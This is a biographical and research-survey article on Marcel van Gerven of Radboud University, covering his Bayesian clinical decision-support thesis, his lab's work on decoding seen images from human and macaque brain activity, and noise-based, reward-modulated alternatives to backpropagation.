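# Marcel van Gerven: Career and Research at Radboud University and the Donders Institute

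## Education, doctorate and posts at Radboud University

Marcel van Gerven is Professor of Artificial Cognitive Systems at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. His research combines artificial intelligence (AI) and neuroscience. He builds computer models that learn, uses them to study the brain, and looks to the brain for ideas on improving them. He came to this field from work on software to help doctors make decisions, the subject of his 2007 doctorate.

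According to his Radboud University staff profile, Marcel van Gerven leads the Artificial Cognitive Systems lab, which is part of the Department of Machine Learning and Neural Computing at the university's Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. He is a Fellow of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine-learning researchers, and directs its Nijmegen unit. He also directs a lab for semiconductor manufacturing within the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch network of labs that universities share with outside partners.

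The Donders Institute is Radboud University's institute for research on the brain and the mind. It has more than 700 researchers from 35 countries, according to *Faculty of Social Sciences*, an undated Radboud text for job applicants. Van Gerven belongs to the institute's Donders Centre for Cognition, which is part of the Faculty of Social Sciences, as is the school of Psychology and Artificial Intelligence. He is a professor of AI, and his nearest colleagues include psychologists, while the university's computer scientists work in a different faculty.

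Most of the lab's models are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and sends the output to the next units. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them, example after example, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones.

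The lab uses AI to model the brain and uses knowledge of the brain to design AI. The wider field that does both is called NeuroAI. According to Radboud University's *Artificial Cognitive Systems*, the group combines computational modelling with neural and behavioural data that it collects while people do demanding mental tasks. Its stated ultimate aim is "to create intelligent machines that think like people".

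### From cognitive science to medical decisions

Van Gerven studied at Radboud, where he took a Bachelor's degree in cognitive science and a Master's in knowledge engineering, which involves putting human expertise into a form that a computer can reason with. He then worked as a scientific programmer at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, spent some time at University College London's Institute of Ophthalmology, and wrote educational software for LCN, a Nijmegen company. These details come from the short curriculum vitae at the end of his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support* (2007).

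Van Gerven returned to the university looking for a job that combined cognitive science and machine learning, and found one as a junior researcher on the ProBayes project, which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded. Theo van der Weide was his main supervisor, and Peter Lucas, who had brought him into the project, was his second. He also worked with physicians at the Netherlands Cancer Institute and with an AI group in Madrid. He defended his thesis on 5 September 2007.

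ProBayes was meant to find out whether Bayesian networks could help doctors in practice. Earlier medical programs had mostly used if-then rules. Mycin, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s for infectious diseases, attached ad hoc certainty scores to its rules. In some systems with scores of this kind, the diagnosis depended on the order in which the user entered the findings. Probability theory avoids this problem, but it long seemed unusable because a full description of a disease needs a probability for every possible combination of symptoms, test results and disorders.

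A Bayesian network gets round this with a graph. Every variable is a node, arrows run from variables to those that depend directly on them, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Each node carries a table with the probabilities of its values given the values of its "parents", the nodes whose arrows point to it. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the matching table entries:

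P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The missing arrows reduce how many numbers are needed. One disease and ten yes-or-no findings have 2,048 combinations, which require 2,047 numbers. If the findings are independent of each other once we know whether the patient has the disease, 21 numbers are enough: one for the disease and two for each finding.

To reason from findings back to causes, the network applies Bayes' rule:

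P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

In an invented example, one patient in a hundred has a disease, and a test comes out positive in 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 10,000 patients, 90 of the 100 sick ones test positive, and so do 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The probability of disease after a positive test is therefore 90 / 585, or about 15%. The doctor also notices a symptom that 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have. Among the patients who tested positive, 72 of the 90 sick ones and 99 of the 495 healthy ones have this symptom, so the probability of disease rises to 72 / 171, or about 42%.

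That second step assumed that test and symptom are independent given the disease. If another condition also affects both, 42% is probably too high, because the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice. Van Gerven thought such assumptions were one reason so few of these networks had succeeded in hospitals. He set out to build models realistic enough for practice, using the knowledge of a few experts and the limited data that hospitals have.

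### Decisions that follow one another

A doctor needs more than a probability to decide what to do. In a small example from the thesis, a finding makes one disorder 99% likely and another 1% likely, but catching the first is worth only 1 point and catching the second is worth 100. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the first and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the second, so under the principle of maximum expected utility, the rational choice is to act on the unlikely disorder.

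The thesis is subtitled "A Rational Approach to Dynamic Decision-Making under Uncertainty", and most of the difficulty comes from the decisions being dynamic. A doctor treats a patient many times, and each treatment changes the patient's later condition, which the doctor can only partly observe. The best choice today may depend on everything observed since the first visit, and the number of possible histories grows with every visit until no computer can go through them all. Van Gerven therefore let each decision depend on a limited memory. He took an existing extension of Bayesian networks, in which some nodes represent decisions and others the value of outcomes, and repeated one such network for every time step, with a few extra variables that summarise the past.

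His test case was chemotherapy for aggressive carcinoid tumours, a cancer of hormone-producing cells. Every three months the doctor chooses a standard dose, a reduced dose or none. The choice may depend on the patient's general health (five levels, excluding death), the recent run of treatment (four levels) and whether the patient has ever had severe bone-marrow depression, a dangerous side effect. With three options in each of the 40 resulting situations, there are 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, possible policies. A policy's score is the expected number of quality-adjusted life years, which give less weight to time in poor health, minus a small cost for the drugs.

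With so many candidates, the program has to search. Van Gerven used simulated annealing, a search that at first accepts some changes that lower the score and gradually stops doing so. A search that changes one rule at a time can get stuck if it keeps only the changes that raise the score. Suppose the current policy is never to test and always to treat. Adding a test only costs money because everyone is treated anyway, and withholding treatment is unsafe because nobody has been tested. Making both changes together would improve the policy, but neither helps alone.

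Twenty runs from random starting points all ended at the same policy, worth about 1.8 quality-adjusted life years. It prescribes a course of chemotherapy if the patient is well enough, at a reduced dose after earlier bone-marrow trouble, then a pause for recovery, then another course. The simple search found this policy too, so the case does not show that the more elaborate method was needed. The expert physician recognised the policy as the protocol in use at the time, and van Gerven concluded that the model validated the protocol. That seems too strong, because the same physician had helped to build the model and had supplied some of its numbers, including the growth rate of an untreated tumour. The match usefully shows that an expert's beliefs and practice are consistent, but it is no evidence that patients on another schedule would do worse.

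A second model, for the slower form of the disease, was much larger, with 218 variables and 74,342 table entries. Van Gerven built it by hand with Babs Taal of the Netherlands Cancer Institute, and in his acknowledgements he recalls her despairing that everything was connected to everything. The model predicted survival less well than a standard statistical regression, but the comparison favoured the regression, which had been fitted to the same patients he tested it on. He also doubted the quality of the database. Unlike the regression, the network could estimate how a particular patient would probably fare, among other things. Van Gerven acknowledged that Bayesian networks, and expert systems in general, were not widely used in hospitals, which he attributed mainly to the work of eliciting knowledge from experts.

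### The move to neuroscience

Neural networks avoid that labour but need much more data. In one chapter of his thesis, Van Gerven already moves in this direction, learning simple diagnostic models directly from small sets of patient records instead of relying on experts. In the last pages, he turns to psychology and asks whether doctors themselves reason by the rules of probability. His impression from working with specialists was that they first jump to a conclusion and can give a causal explanation afterwards if pressed.

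By the time his thesis went to print, van Gerven had switched to working on brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain signals alone. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Radboud's Information and Knowledge Systems group and worked with researchers at the F. C. Donders Centre for Cognitive Neuroimaging. He used signals from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head.

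The step from diagnosis to brain-computer interfaces is smaller than it sounds, because both involve inferring a hidden cause from its effects. Diagnosis infers a disease from findings, and a brain-computer interface infers an intention from a noisy signal. Bayes' rule applies to both, and researchers in both areas usually have fewer examples than they would like.

In the thesis, van Gerven also thanks Tom Heskes for the chance to develop further in "a very exciting field", most likely this one. Heskes, a professor of AI in Radboud's computer science institute, also takes a probabilistic approach. On his university web page, *Tom Heskes*, he describes using probability calculus and statistics to develop and understand systems that learn from data. Van Gerven's later work still made some use of probabilistic methods. The abstract of a talk he gave in 2018 is mostly about neural networks, but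 it also mentions Gaussian processes, a Bayesian technique for estimating an unknown function and the uncertainty about it. His lab used them to estimate how activity in one part of the brain influences activity in another.

Ali Bahramisharif was van Gerven's graduate student from 2008 to 2012, according to *Marcel A. J. van Gerven, Ph.D* on Neurotree, a user-edited family tree of neuroscientists. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marcel Antonius Johannes van Gerven* lists 2012 as the year of Bahramisharif's doctorate.

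### Vidi grant, chair and ELLIS unit

Van Gerven is also a Vidi laureate. The Vidi is the middle of NWO's three personal grants, between the Veni and the Vici. It goes to researchers with several years of experience after the doctorate, who may choose their subject freely, according to NWO's *13 Vidi grants for innovative physicists* (2016). It pays for building up a line of research and a group to pursue it, and was worth 800,000 euros in the 2017 round, according to NWO's *Vidi grant worth 800,000 euros for 89 researches* (2017). Researchers in the Netherlands often stop working in another person's group at this stage. Van Gerven most likely received his Vidi before 2018, since Radboud University's *Vidi grants* does not list him among the winners from that year onwards.

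Van Gerven became a full professor between February and October 2018, if two talk announcements from Dartmouth College were up to date. *CCN talk February 23, 2018* (2018) lists him as an associate professor whose lab was already called Artificial Cognitive Systems. *CCN talk October 13, 2018* (2018) lists him as Professor of Artificial Cognitive Systems in Radboud's Department of Artificial Intelligence.

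The two abstracts, which share most of their text, outline the lab's work at the time. The lab used neural networks to model how the brain processes information and to reconstruct from brain activity what a person perceives. In February he also promised work on restoring function in blind people and on "empathic robots" that recognise somebody's personality. The October version keeps the restoration of neural function but omits the robots.

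His department has since become Machine Learning and Neural Computing. His role at the ICAI lab may be his newest, since *Marcel van Gerven* (2025), a profile by the Geneva foundation GESDA, lists his other posts but not that one.

Van Gerven directs the Nijmegen ELLIS unit, which connects machine-learning researchers from different parts of the university. The unit includes the group of Heskes, whom van Gerven thanked in 2007. Heskes is also an ELLIS Fellow, and his computer science institute belongs to the Faculty of Science.

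## Predicting brain activity and reconstructing what people see

Van Gerven's work on vision also uses Bayes' rule to infer from brain activity which picture a person is looking at. The early studies used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, often 2 millimetres on each side, and records one number for each.

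### Encoding and decoding

An encoding model predicts the brain activity that a stimulus will evoke. In van Gerven's work it usually has this form:

y = Bφ(x) + noise

Here x is the image, y is the list of responses (one per voxel), and φ(x) is a list of features of the image, such as the edges at each position. B is a table of weights giving each feature's effect on each voxel. The function φ can be complicated, but the step from features to responses is only a weighted sum. If such a sum predicts a voxel well, the features must already contain much of what the voxel responds to. Researchers fit B on some images and test it on others, usually by correlating predicted with measured responses.

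Decoding works in the other direction, from brain activity to the stimulus. *Brain2GAN* (Dado, Papale and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three decoding tasks: classification assigns the stimulus to a category, identification picks it out of a known set, and reconstruction recreates it. Reconstruction is the hardest because the possible pictures are unlimited.

An encoding model can also serve for decoding, through Bayes' rule:

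p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

The encoding model gives p(y|x), the probability of the measured responses if the person were looking at picture x. The prior, p(x), is the probability of the picture before anyone looks at the scan. The rule uses the sign ∝, "proportional to", because it leaves out a factor that is the same for every picture. The reconstruction is the picture with the highest product of p(y|x) and p(x).

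Without the prior, the reconstruction is rarely recognisable. The experiments with handwritten letters estimated 3,136 pixels from about 1,200 noisy voxels, so a huge number of pictures fitted the responses about equally well, and nearly all of them looked like speckle. The prior gives more weight to the few that look like letters.

In his slides *Decoding conceptual representations*, van Gerven computes how each pair of pixels varies together in a separate collection of handwritten characters, and uses this as a prior to estimate all pixels at once. An invented example with two neighbouring pixels shows the effect. Across many letters, the brightness of each pixel, measured from its average, has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. One voxel responds with the brightness of the first pixel plus noise, which also has a variance of 1, and its response is 2. Without the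 prior, the best guess for the first pixel is 2, and the second cannot be guessed. With the prior, the guess for the first falls to 1, because noise explains half of the response on average. The correlation then gives a guess of 0.8 for the second, although no voxel responded to it.

### Handwritten letters

Sanne Schoenmakers, then a doctoral student, reconstructed letters in this way in 2013 with van Gerven, Heskes and Markus Barth. In Medical Xpress' *Computer can read letters directly from the brain* (2013), van Gerven explained that the voxels alone gave a fuzzy speckle pattern, which the model pushed towards the best match once it had information about what letters look like. He hoped to extend the method to dreams and mental images, and said that reconstructions show whether a model "approaches reality".

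Scores for a refined version are a reason for some caution about that last point. In *Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity* (2015), Schoenmakers, Güçlü and colleagues showed three people 360 handwritten characters, 60 each of B, R, A, I, N and S, and kept 72 for testing. The 2013 method had used one prior for all letters. The new one gave each letter its own prior, worked out which letter was most probable, and used that letter's prior to reconstruct the picture. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, predicting pixels directly without a prior gave an average similarity of 0.02 or less. The new method reached 0.12 to 0.17, even with a prior that covered every letter of the alphabet except X.

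The method identified the correct letter for 56%, 42% and 64% of the test images in the three participants, compared with 17% expected from guessing among six letters. A plain classifier, which identified the letter from the same brain area without reconstructing the image, scored 54%, 44% and 51%, and the difference was not significant. The prior made the pictures much more legible without clearly improving letter identification. It could also produce a legible but incorrect letter, as when one participant's "S" was reconstructed as a "B".

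### Layers of a network and areas of the brain

Pixels are poor features for brain areas that respond to whole objects. Umut Güçlü, who became one of van Gerven's closest collaborators, worked with him on better ones. They first used features that a program had learned from unlabelled images, then turned to a deep neural network. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) describes the second study and appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2015.

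Their network had eight layers and had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. Early layers in such networks respond to edges and textures, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. The brain data came from a public dataset in which one person had looked at 1,750 greyscale photographs, used to train the encoding models, and another 120, used to test them. For each of 25,915 voxels at the back of the brain, Güçlü and van Gerven fitted a separate model on each layer and noted which layer best predicted the voxel's activity.

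They then compared the layers with the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. The average best-matching layer rose along the chain, from 1.8 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in LOC, an area that responds to objects. This order is a real finding because nobody had fitted the network to brain data beforehand. It is weaker evidence about which features the areas use, since some of the match may come only from deeper layers and later brain areas both drawing on larger parts of the image.

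The predictions also left much unexplained. Only 13% of the voxels were predictable enough to analyse. Among these, the typical correlation was 0.51 in V1 and 0.30 in LOC, so the predictions explained about 26% and 9% of the variation in the responses.

Using all four areas, the model identified the correct photograph every time, both from a set of 120 and from a set of 1,870. Using only V4 and LOC, its accuracy was 55% with the smaller set and 38% with the larger one, and the pictures it wrongly chose often had a similar meaning to the correct one but a different layout.

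### Faces

Yağmur Güçlütürk, another long-standing collaborator at the Donders Institute, combined the two lines of research in *Deep adversarial neural decoding* (Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues, 2017), a study of faces on which she and Güçlü are equal first authors. Two people in the scanner saw 700 faces twice each for training and 48 others 13 times each for testing.

The method first ran every face through a face-recognition network and reduced the output to 699 features. A linear encoding model related these features to the voxels, and Bayes' rule gave the most probable features for a new brain response. A second network, the generator, turned the features into a 64-by-64-pixel picture. It was trained on 202,599 celebrity portraits alongside a third network, which learned to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones. This set-up is called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

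The generator could not copy a face perfectly even from exact features, so Güçlütürk and colleagues used its best attempt as the standard. Reconstructions from brain activity reached about 65% of that standard in correlation with the original pixels and about 83% in structural similarity. They matched many originals in gender, skin colour and facial features. But the generator produces a plausible face from almost any input, so realism is little evidence about the brain data. Identification accuracy is a better measure. The right person could be identified from a reconstruction, among similar or dissimilar faces, 57% to 62% of the time, compared with 3% to 8% by chance.

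### Recordings from inside the brain

fMRI is slow and coarse. For their later work the Nijmegen researchers joined Paolo Papale and Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience in Amsterdam, who record from electrodes in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. In *Brain2GAN*, Thirza Dado and Papale's team used 15 electrode arrays in V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the end of the ventral stream.

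Dado's idea was to show the monkey pictures made by a GAN. The GAN generated each picture from a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers knew its exact features and needed only a linear decoder to predict those numbers from brain activity. They trained it on 4,000 faces and, separately, on 4,000 images of objects and scenes. The reconstructions resembled the test images in details such as pose, hair and lighting, and on every measure they were closer to the originals than random pictures from the same GAN were. For objects and scenes, V1 contributed most to the simple features and IT to the complex ones. The main results come from one monkey. All the pictures were synthetic, so the results do not show how well the method works on real photographs.

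Dado also worked with people in an fMRI scanner. According to Radboud University's *Mind Reading*, the decoder recognised a person's pose easily but had great difficulty recognising a smile. She has since completed her doctorate and now studies curiosity as a postdoctoral researcher at Donders.

Lynn Le, also at Donders, reconstructed real photographs in *MonkeySee* (2024), written with Papale and colleagues. The team trained a decoder on one macaque's responses to 22,248 photographs and tested it on 100. The decoder places the signal from each electrode on a map of the visual field, and a neural network turns the map into a picture. The team scored the reconstructions by running them and the original photographs through an image-recognition network and correlating that network's responses to the two. The best version, which also used the timing of the signals, scored 0.37 in the network's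 first layer and 0.61 in its last, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 for a simpler decoder.

*Inverse receptive field attention for naturalistic image reconstruction from the brain* (Le, Dado and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a decoder that learns which neurons respond to each pixel while it learns to reconstruct images. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field to which it responds, so the paper calls the set of neurons that respond to a pixel its inverse receptive field. With 64 feature channels, the decoder scored 0.30 in the first layer and 0.52 in the last. These scores were lower than *MonkeySee*'s in every layer, though both papers report the same scores for the simpler decoder. The new decoder's advantage is that researchers can inspect what it learned. Its maps for V1 were more local than those for V4 and IT, as anatomy would suggest, although the decoder was not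 given that information.

Van Gerven co-authored all three macaque papers. Güçlü is listed last on each, the position usually given to the senior researcher, so he most likely directs this line of work now.

Other researchers have used the Amsterdam recordings. *Simple Models, Rich Representations* (2026) uses a dataset that Papale and colleagues released in 2025, which covers two macaques and about 25,000 photographs. Van Gerven's old hope of decoding mental images also looks more realistic. *MIRAGE* (2026) provides evidence that a decoder trained on fMRI data from people looking at pictures can decode pictures they only imagine.

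### Does good prediction mean a good model of the brain?

A network can predict brain responses well without working as the brain does. Different computations can produce similar results, and fitting the weights makes it easier for a wrong model to predict well. In the study of layers and areas, the first layer alone had 131,424 features for each voxel, with 1,750 pictures for fitting their weights. Güçlü and van Gerven limited the size of the weights and tested on new pictures, which guards against fitting noise, but a flexible sum of so many features can still match responses that the brain computes differently.

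Dado and colleagues compared features from their image-generating GAN with features from an early layer of a recognition network. Averaged over all electrodes, the two predicted the monkey's responses about equally well, for faces and for other images. But the results differed by brain area. The GAN's features did best mainly in IT, at the opposite end of the ventral stream from where early layers usually do best.

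Another limitation of the network in the 2015 study is that it processes an image in a single pass and gives one fixed set of responses, whereas brain activity keeps changing while an animal looks at the image. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) reports that these changes in macaque IT carry information about an object's category that a single snapshot lacks. A single-pass network can match the averaged response and still miss these changes.

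Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, accepts that researchers often cannot tell rival models apart using ordinary images. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) describes his solution, which is to design images on which the models disagree. All the models and almost all people read a normal 3 or 7 correctly. Researchers can instead generate an ambiguous image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and then ask people what they see.

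Kriegeskorte, Tal Golan and Prashant Raju tried this in 2020 with digits and small photographs. Networks that model what the images in each class look like predicted people's judgements better than networks that only learn to label them, though none predicted the judgements completely. The method can therefore distinguish between models that perform equally well on ordinary images. But the experiment tested only judgements, and two models that agree on every judgement could still differ in their internal processing, so the same approach is needed with brain recordings.

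The objection is serious for anyone who wants to explain vision, but a decoder that correctly reconstructs what a person saw is useful whether or not it resembles the brain.

### Visual prostheses and the Dutch Brain Interface Initiative

One possible use is a visual prosthesis, which would send a camera's signal to a blind person's visual cortex through electrodes. An encoding model could predict the activity that a scene would evoke in a sighted brain, and the device would stimulate the cortex to approximate that activity. Roelfsema's group has worked on the electrical stimulation, and in 2020 Xing Chen and colleagues reported that monkeys could perceive shapes through an implant in the visual cortex. Van Gerven was not an author of that study.

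Le and colleagues, including van Gerven, warn that decoding images well from brain activity does not solve the problem of producing them through stimulation. Electrical pulses do not reproduce the natural dynamics of the cortex, so the sites most informative for decoding an image may be the wrong ones to stimulate. The team's models also learn from still images, while a person with a prosthesis would move around and their brain would adapt to the device.

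Francesco Battaglia of the Donders Institute leads the Dutch Brain Interface Initiative, a ten-year programme of research on both reading and stimulating the brain. Radboud University's *Dutch Brain Interface Initiative (DBI2)* describes it as fundamental research, with more than 60 researchers developing interfaces that disturb the brain as little as possible. NWO funds it through its Gravitation programme, with 21.9 million euros according to Radboud University's *Dutch Brain Interfaces Initiative DBI2*. Michael Tangermann, whose Radboud lab works mainly on the project's computational and hardware problems, names Battaglia and van Gerven as close collaborators in it.

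## Learning without backpropagation, neuromorphic computing and the semiconductor lab

The networks that van Gerven's group uses to model vision learn by backpropagation, the standard training method in AI. Since at least 2020 he has also worked on methods that don't use it, mostly with Nasir Ahmad and Jesús García Fernández of the same department. They want to understand how brains learn and to find learning rules that suit low-power chips.

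### Backpropagation and its critics

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. The network first processes an input layer by layer and stores the activity of every unit. A loss function then scores the output, and a lower score is better. In a second pass, the algorithm works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. Training then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The two passes give the exact gradient however many weights there are, and this efficiency is the main reason the method dominates.

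*A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) reviews the usual reasons for doubting that a brain could learn by backpropagation. To send errors backwards, the brain would need return connections exactly as strong as the forward ones. Each neuron would also need its own error signal, based on events many connections away, but a synapse mostly has access to the activity of the two neurons it joins and to chemicals such as dopamine that spread over whole regions. Backpropagation also separates using the network from training it, and it needs smooth functions, while neurons fire all-or-nothing spikes.

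On the other hand, the review notes that networks trained by backpropagation often develop features resembling those in neural recordings, as van Gerven and Güçlü found for the ventral stream. But a different learning rule could produce similar features.

Backpropagation is also hard to run on neuromorphic chips, which save energy by imitating the brain. Their memory sits next to the processing circuits, and a circuit works only when a signal arrives. According to *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of learning rules for networks of spiking neurons, such chips have little support for globally synchronised communication, which makes it hard to send errors over long distances. In *Noise-based reward-modulated learning*, García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025) add that backpropagation has to store activity and move large amounts of data, which uses most of the energy in deep learning, and that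 it cannot tolerate the noise in these circuits. They call backpropagation and neuromorphic hardware fundamentally incompatible. This applies mainly to learning on the chip itself, since engineers can train a network on an ordinary computer and copy the weights across.

### Learning from noise and reward

Zeroth-order optimization works without computing a gradient. Its simplest form for neural networks is weight perturbation, in which the computer changes all the weights by small random amounts, runs the network again and compares the two losses. It then moves the weights in the direction of the random change if the loss fell, or in the opposite direction if it rose. Individual updates are noisy, but on average they follow the gradient.

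Weight perturbation needs a run without noise for comparison, and it needs to know exactly what the noise was. A brain or a noisy chip may have neither. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2024), in *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Adaptation as a Mechanism for Learning in Brains and Machines*, propose a rule that avoids both requirements. It gives every parameter θ a slowly changing mean μ:

dθ = λ(μ − θ)dt + σdW

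dμ = ηδ(θ − μ)dt

In the first equation, the random term σdW perturbs θ while λ(μ − θ) pulls it back towards μ. Together they form an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of noise around a mean. In the second equation, δ is the current reward minus a running average of recent rewards, and η is the learning rate. μ moves towards the current value of θ when the reward is better than usual and away from it when the reward is worse.

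In an example of a single step, the model's output is tanh(θx), where tanh is a function that levels off at 1 and −1. The input x is 1 and the target is tanh(1), or about 0.762, so the best value of θ is 1. The reward is minus the squared error. μ is 0, where the reward is −0.580, and the running average of the reward is also −0.580. The learning rate is 1 and the time step is 0.05.

- If noise has pushed θ to 0.2, the output is 0.197 and the reward is −0.318. Then δ is about 0.262, and μ changes by 0.262 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about +0.0026.
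- If noise has pushed θ to −0.2, the output is −0.197 and the reward is −0.920. Then δ is about −0.340, and μ changes by −0.340 × −0.2 × 0.05, or about +0.0034.

Both the good trial and the bad one move μ up, towards 1. At this rate, reaching 1 takes hundreds of steps. Updating each parameter requires only its own two values and δ, which all the parameters share, much like a chemical signal released throughout a brain region. The parameters never settle completely. In the paper's one-parameter test, with λ = 1 and σ = 0.3, θ is typically about 0.21 away from its mean. García Fernández and his co-authors regard this continued movement as an advantage, because the search for better values continues and the system can adapt if the task changes.

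They tested the rule by predicting the temperature in Szeged, Hungary, 24 hours ahead from six weather readings. Predicted and true temperatures had a correlation of 0.871 on data not used for learning. They compared the trained model with an untrained one, which is easy to beat. The trained model relied mostly on the current temperature, so much of its accuracy may come from consecutive days having similar temperatures.

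In a control task, the rule trained a controller to hold a randomly jostled particle near a fixed point. The learned weights for position and velocity were both negative, as they should be, since the controller has to push against any drift. A third test applied the rule to its own noise level σ, a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. When the best value of θ suddenly switched from 1 to −1, σ rose, which sped up the search, and later fell again. The system adapted faster than one with constant noise.

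All these models had only one to six parameters for the task itself, so the paper shows that the rule works but gives little evidence about whether it could train a useful neural network.

*Noise-based reward-modulated learning* goes further in that direction by adding noise to the neurons instead of the weights and allowing rewards to arrive late. Each synapse keeps a running record, or eligibility trace, of its input, the noise in the receiving neuron and how far the noise changed the probability of the chosen action. When a reward arrives, δ turns this record into a weight change. García Fernández and colleagues tested the rule on three small simulated tasks, in which it had to move to a target on a ring, swing up a two-part arm and balance a pole on a cart. By the end of training, it performed about as well as the same method with exact gradients. It also worked with three hidden layers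 on the arm and pole tasks, where an earlier noise-based rule mostly failed. It took longer to learn, especially in deeper networks. The gradient-based method was deliberately simple, so the similar results don't show how the rule compares with the best methods for such tasks.

This rule compares a noisy run with a clean one, but the average of several noisy runs can replace the clean run. Two noisy runs were enough on the arm task.

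### Does the brain learn this way?

In their 2025 review, García Fernández and colleagues argue that biological learning may be a form of zeroth-order optimization. They describe it as probing and reinforcing. The brain probes through its own noise, since synapses release neurotransmitter at random and neurons sometimes fire spontaneously. Signals such as dopamine, which reflects whether a reward was larger or smaller than expected, provide the reinforcement. Eligibility traces connect the probing to the reinforcement by marking recently active synapses.

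Each of these ingredients has support from neuroscience. The review also cites models that combine them, including Ila Fiete and colleagues' model of how birds learn to sing and Robert Legenstein and colleagues' model of how neurons change during a brain-computer interface task. This evidence makes the theory plausible, but the brain could use noise for exploration and still have more specific error signals in some circuits.

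The review concedes that zeroth-order methods generally need more samples and converge more slowly, above all when there are many parameters. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, a paper that van Gerven co-authored, give a formula for the problem. With Gaussian noise, m weights and n random trials, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

(m + 1)/n × (squared length of the true gradient)

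A network with a million weights would need about a million trials per update just to reduce the error in the gradient estimate to the size of the gradient itself. Learning can still progress with much worse estimates because the errors partly cancel over many updates, but each update has to be small.

Adding noise to neurons instead of weights reduces the error by a factor of about 1,000 in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, because the layer has a million weights but only 1,000 output neurons to disturb. Yet the human brain has some 86 billion neurons, and animals can learn some things in a handful of trials. This seems to me the hardest problem for the theory, unless the brain probes only small circuits or chooses well which directions to probe.

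### Better guesses and larger networks

Van Gerven's group has tried to learn more from each noisy trial, partly through decorrelation. If two inputs to a layer always rise together, a learning rule cannot separate their contributions to an improvement. The group therefore places a matrix in front of each layer and gradually trains it to remove such correlations, using only information available at that layer.

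Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad (2023), in *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, combined this with node perturbation, the general name for adding noise to neurons. They compared the standard method with two new versions. One uses the total change in each neuron's activity, including noise passed on from earlier layers, so it works even when the added noise is unknown. The other adds noise to one layer at a time, which gives better estimates but needs a separate run for every layer. The results below, from the June 2026 revision, are test accuracies for a network with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

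| Learning method | Without decorrelation | With decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard node perturbation | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Activity-based version | 32.9% | 44.4% |
| One layer at a time | 35.1% | 46.3% |
| Backpropagation | 51.5% | 54.3% |

Decorrelation matters far more here than the choice between the noise-based methods. It also improves backpropagation, which therefore keeps its lead.

Tiny ImageNet, with 200 categories, was harder. With one noise sample per update, the new methods reached only about 2% accuracy. With 100 samples, the layer-by-layer version reached 13.4%, close to backpropagation's 14.5%, though 14.5% is itself a low standard. Because the network had six layers, this version needed about 600 noisy runs per update. Dalm and his co-authors point out that hardware could carry out the runs in parallel, which would save time but not reduce the amount of computation.

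Decorrelation has so far been more useful in combination with backpropagation. In *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation*, Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Ordinary backpropagation took 3.7 hours to reach its best test accuracy of 54.1%. The decorrelated version reached that level in 1.5 hours and 55.2% in 2.3 hours, although each pass through the data took 13% longer. The team did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on altered copies of the images. Such networks normally reach about 70% with a full training recipe, where the time saved might differ.

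*An Educated Guess*, which appeared in November 2026, proposes a way to choose better random weight changes. The gradient of a layer's weights depends on the layer's inputs, so changes in directions that never appear in the inputs are wasted. Hübotter and colleagues therefore concentrate the noise in directions where the inputs are strong. A setting, κ, controls the degree of concentration. At 0 the method is ordinary weight perturbation, and as κ grows without limit, all the noise goes into the single strongest direction. Agreement with backpropagation improved steadily as κ rose from 0 to 1 and hardly at all beyond about 2. The method is biased because it neglects weak input directions that may still matter, but a later correction can remove the bias.

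Work elsewhere in 2026 offers mixed evidence on whether such methods scale. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) used zeroth-order methods on language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They put the memory needed for the largest at about 60 gigabytes, compared with 600 for backpropagation with a common optimizer. But these models had already learned language through backpropagation, and the new method only adapted them to particular tasks. Adapting a trained model is probably easier than training one from scratch, because changing it in a few directions can be enough.

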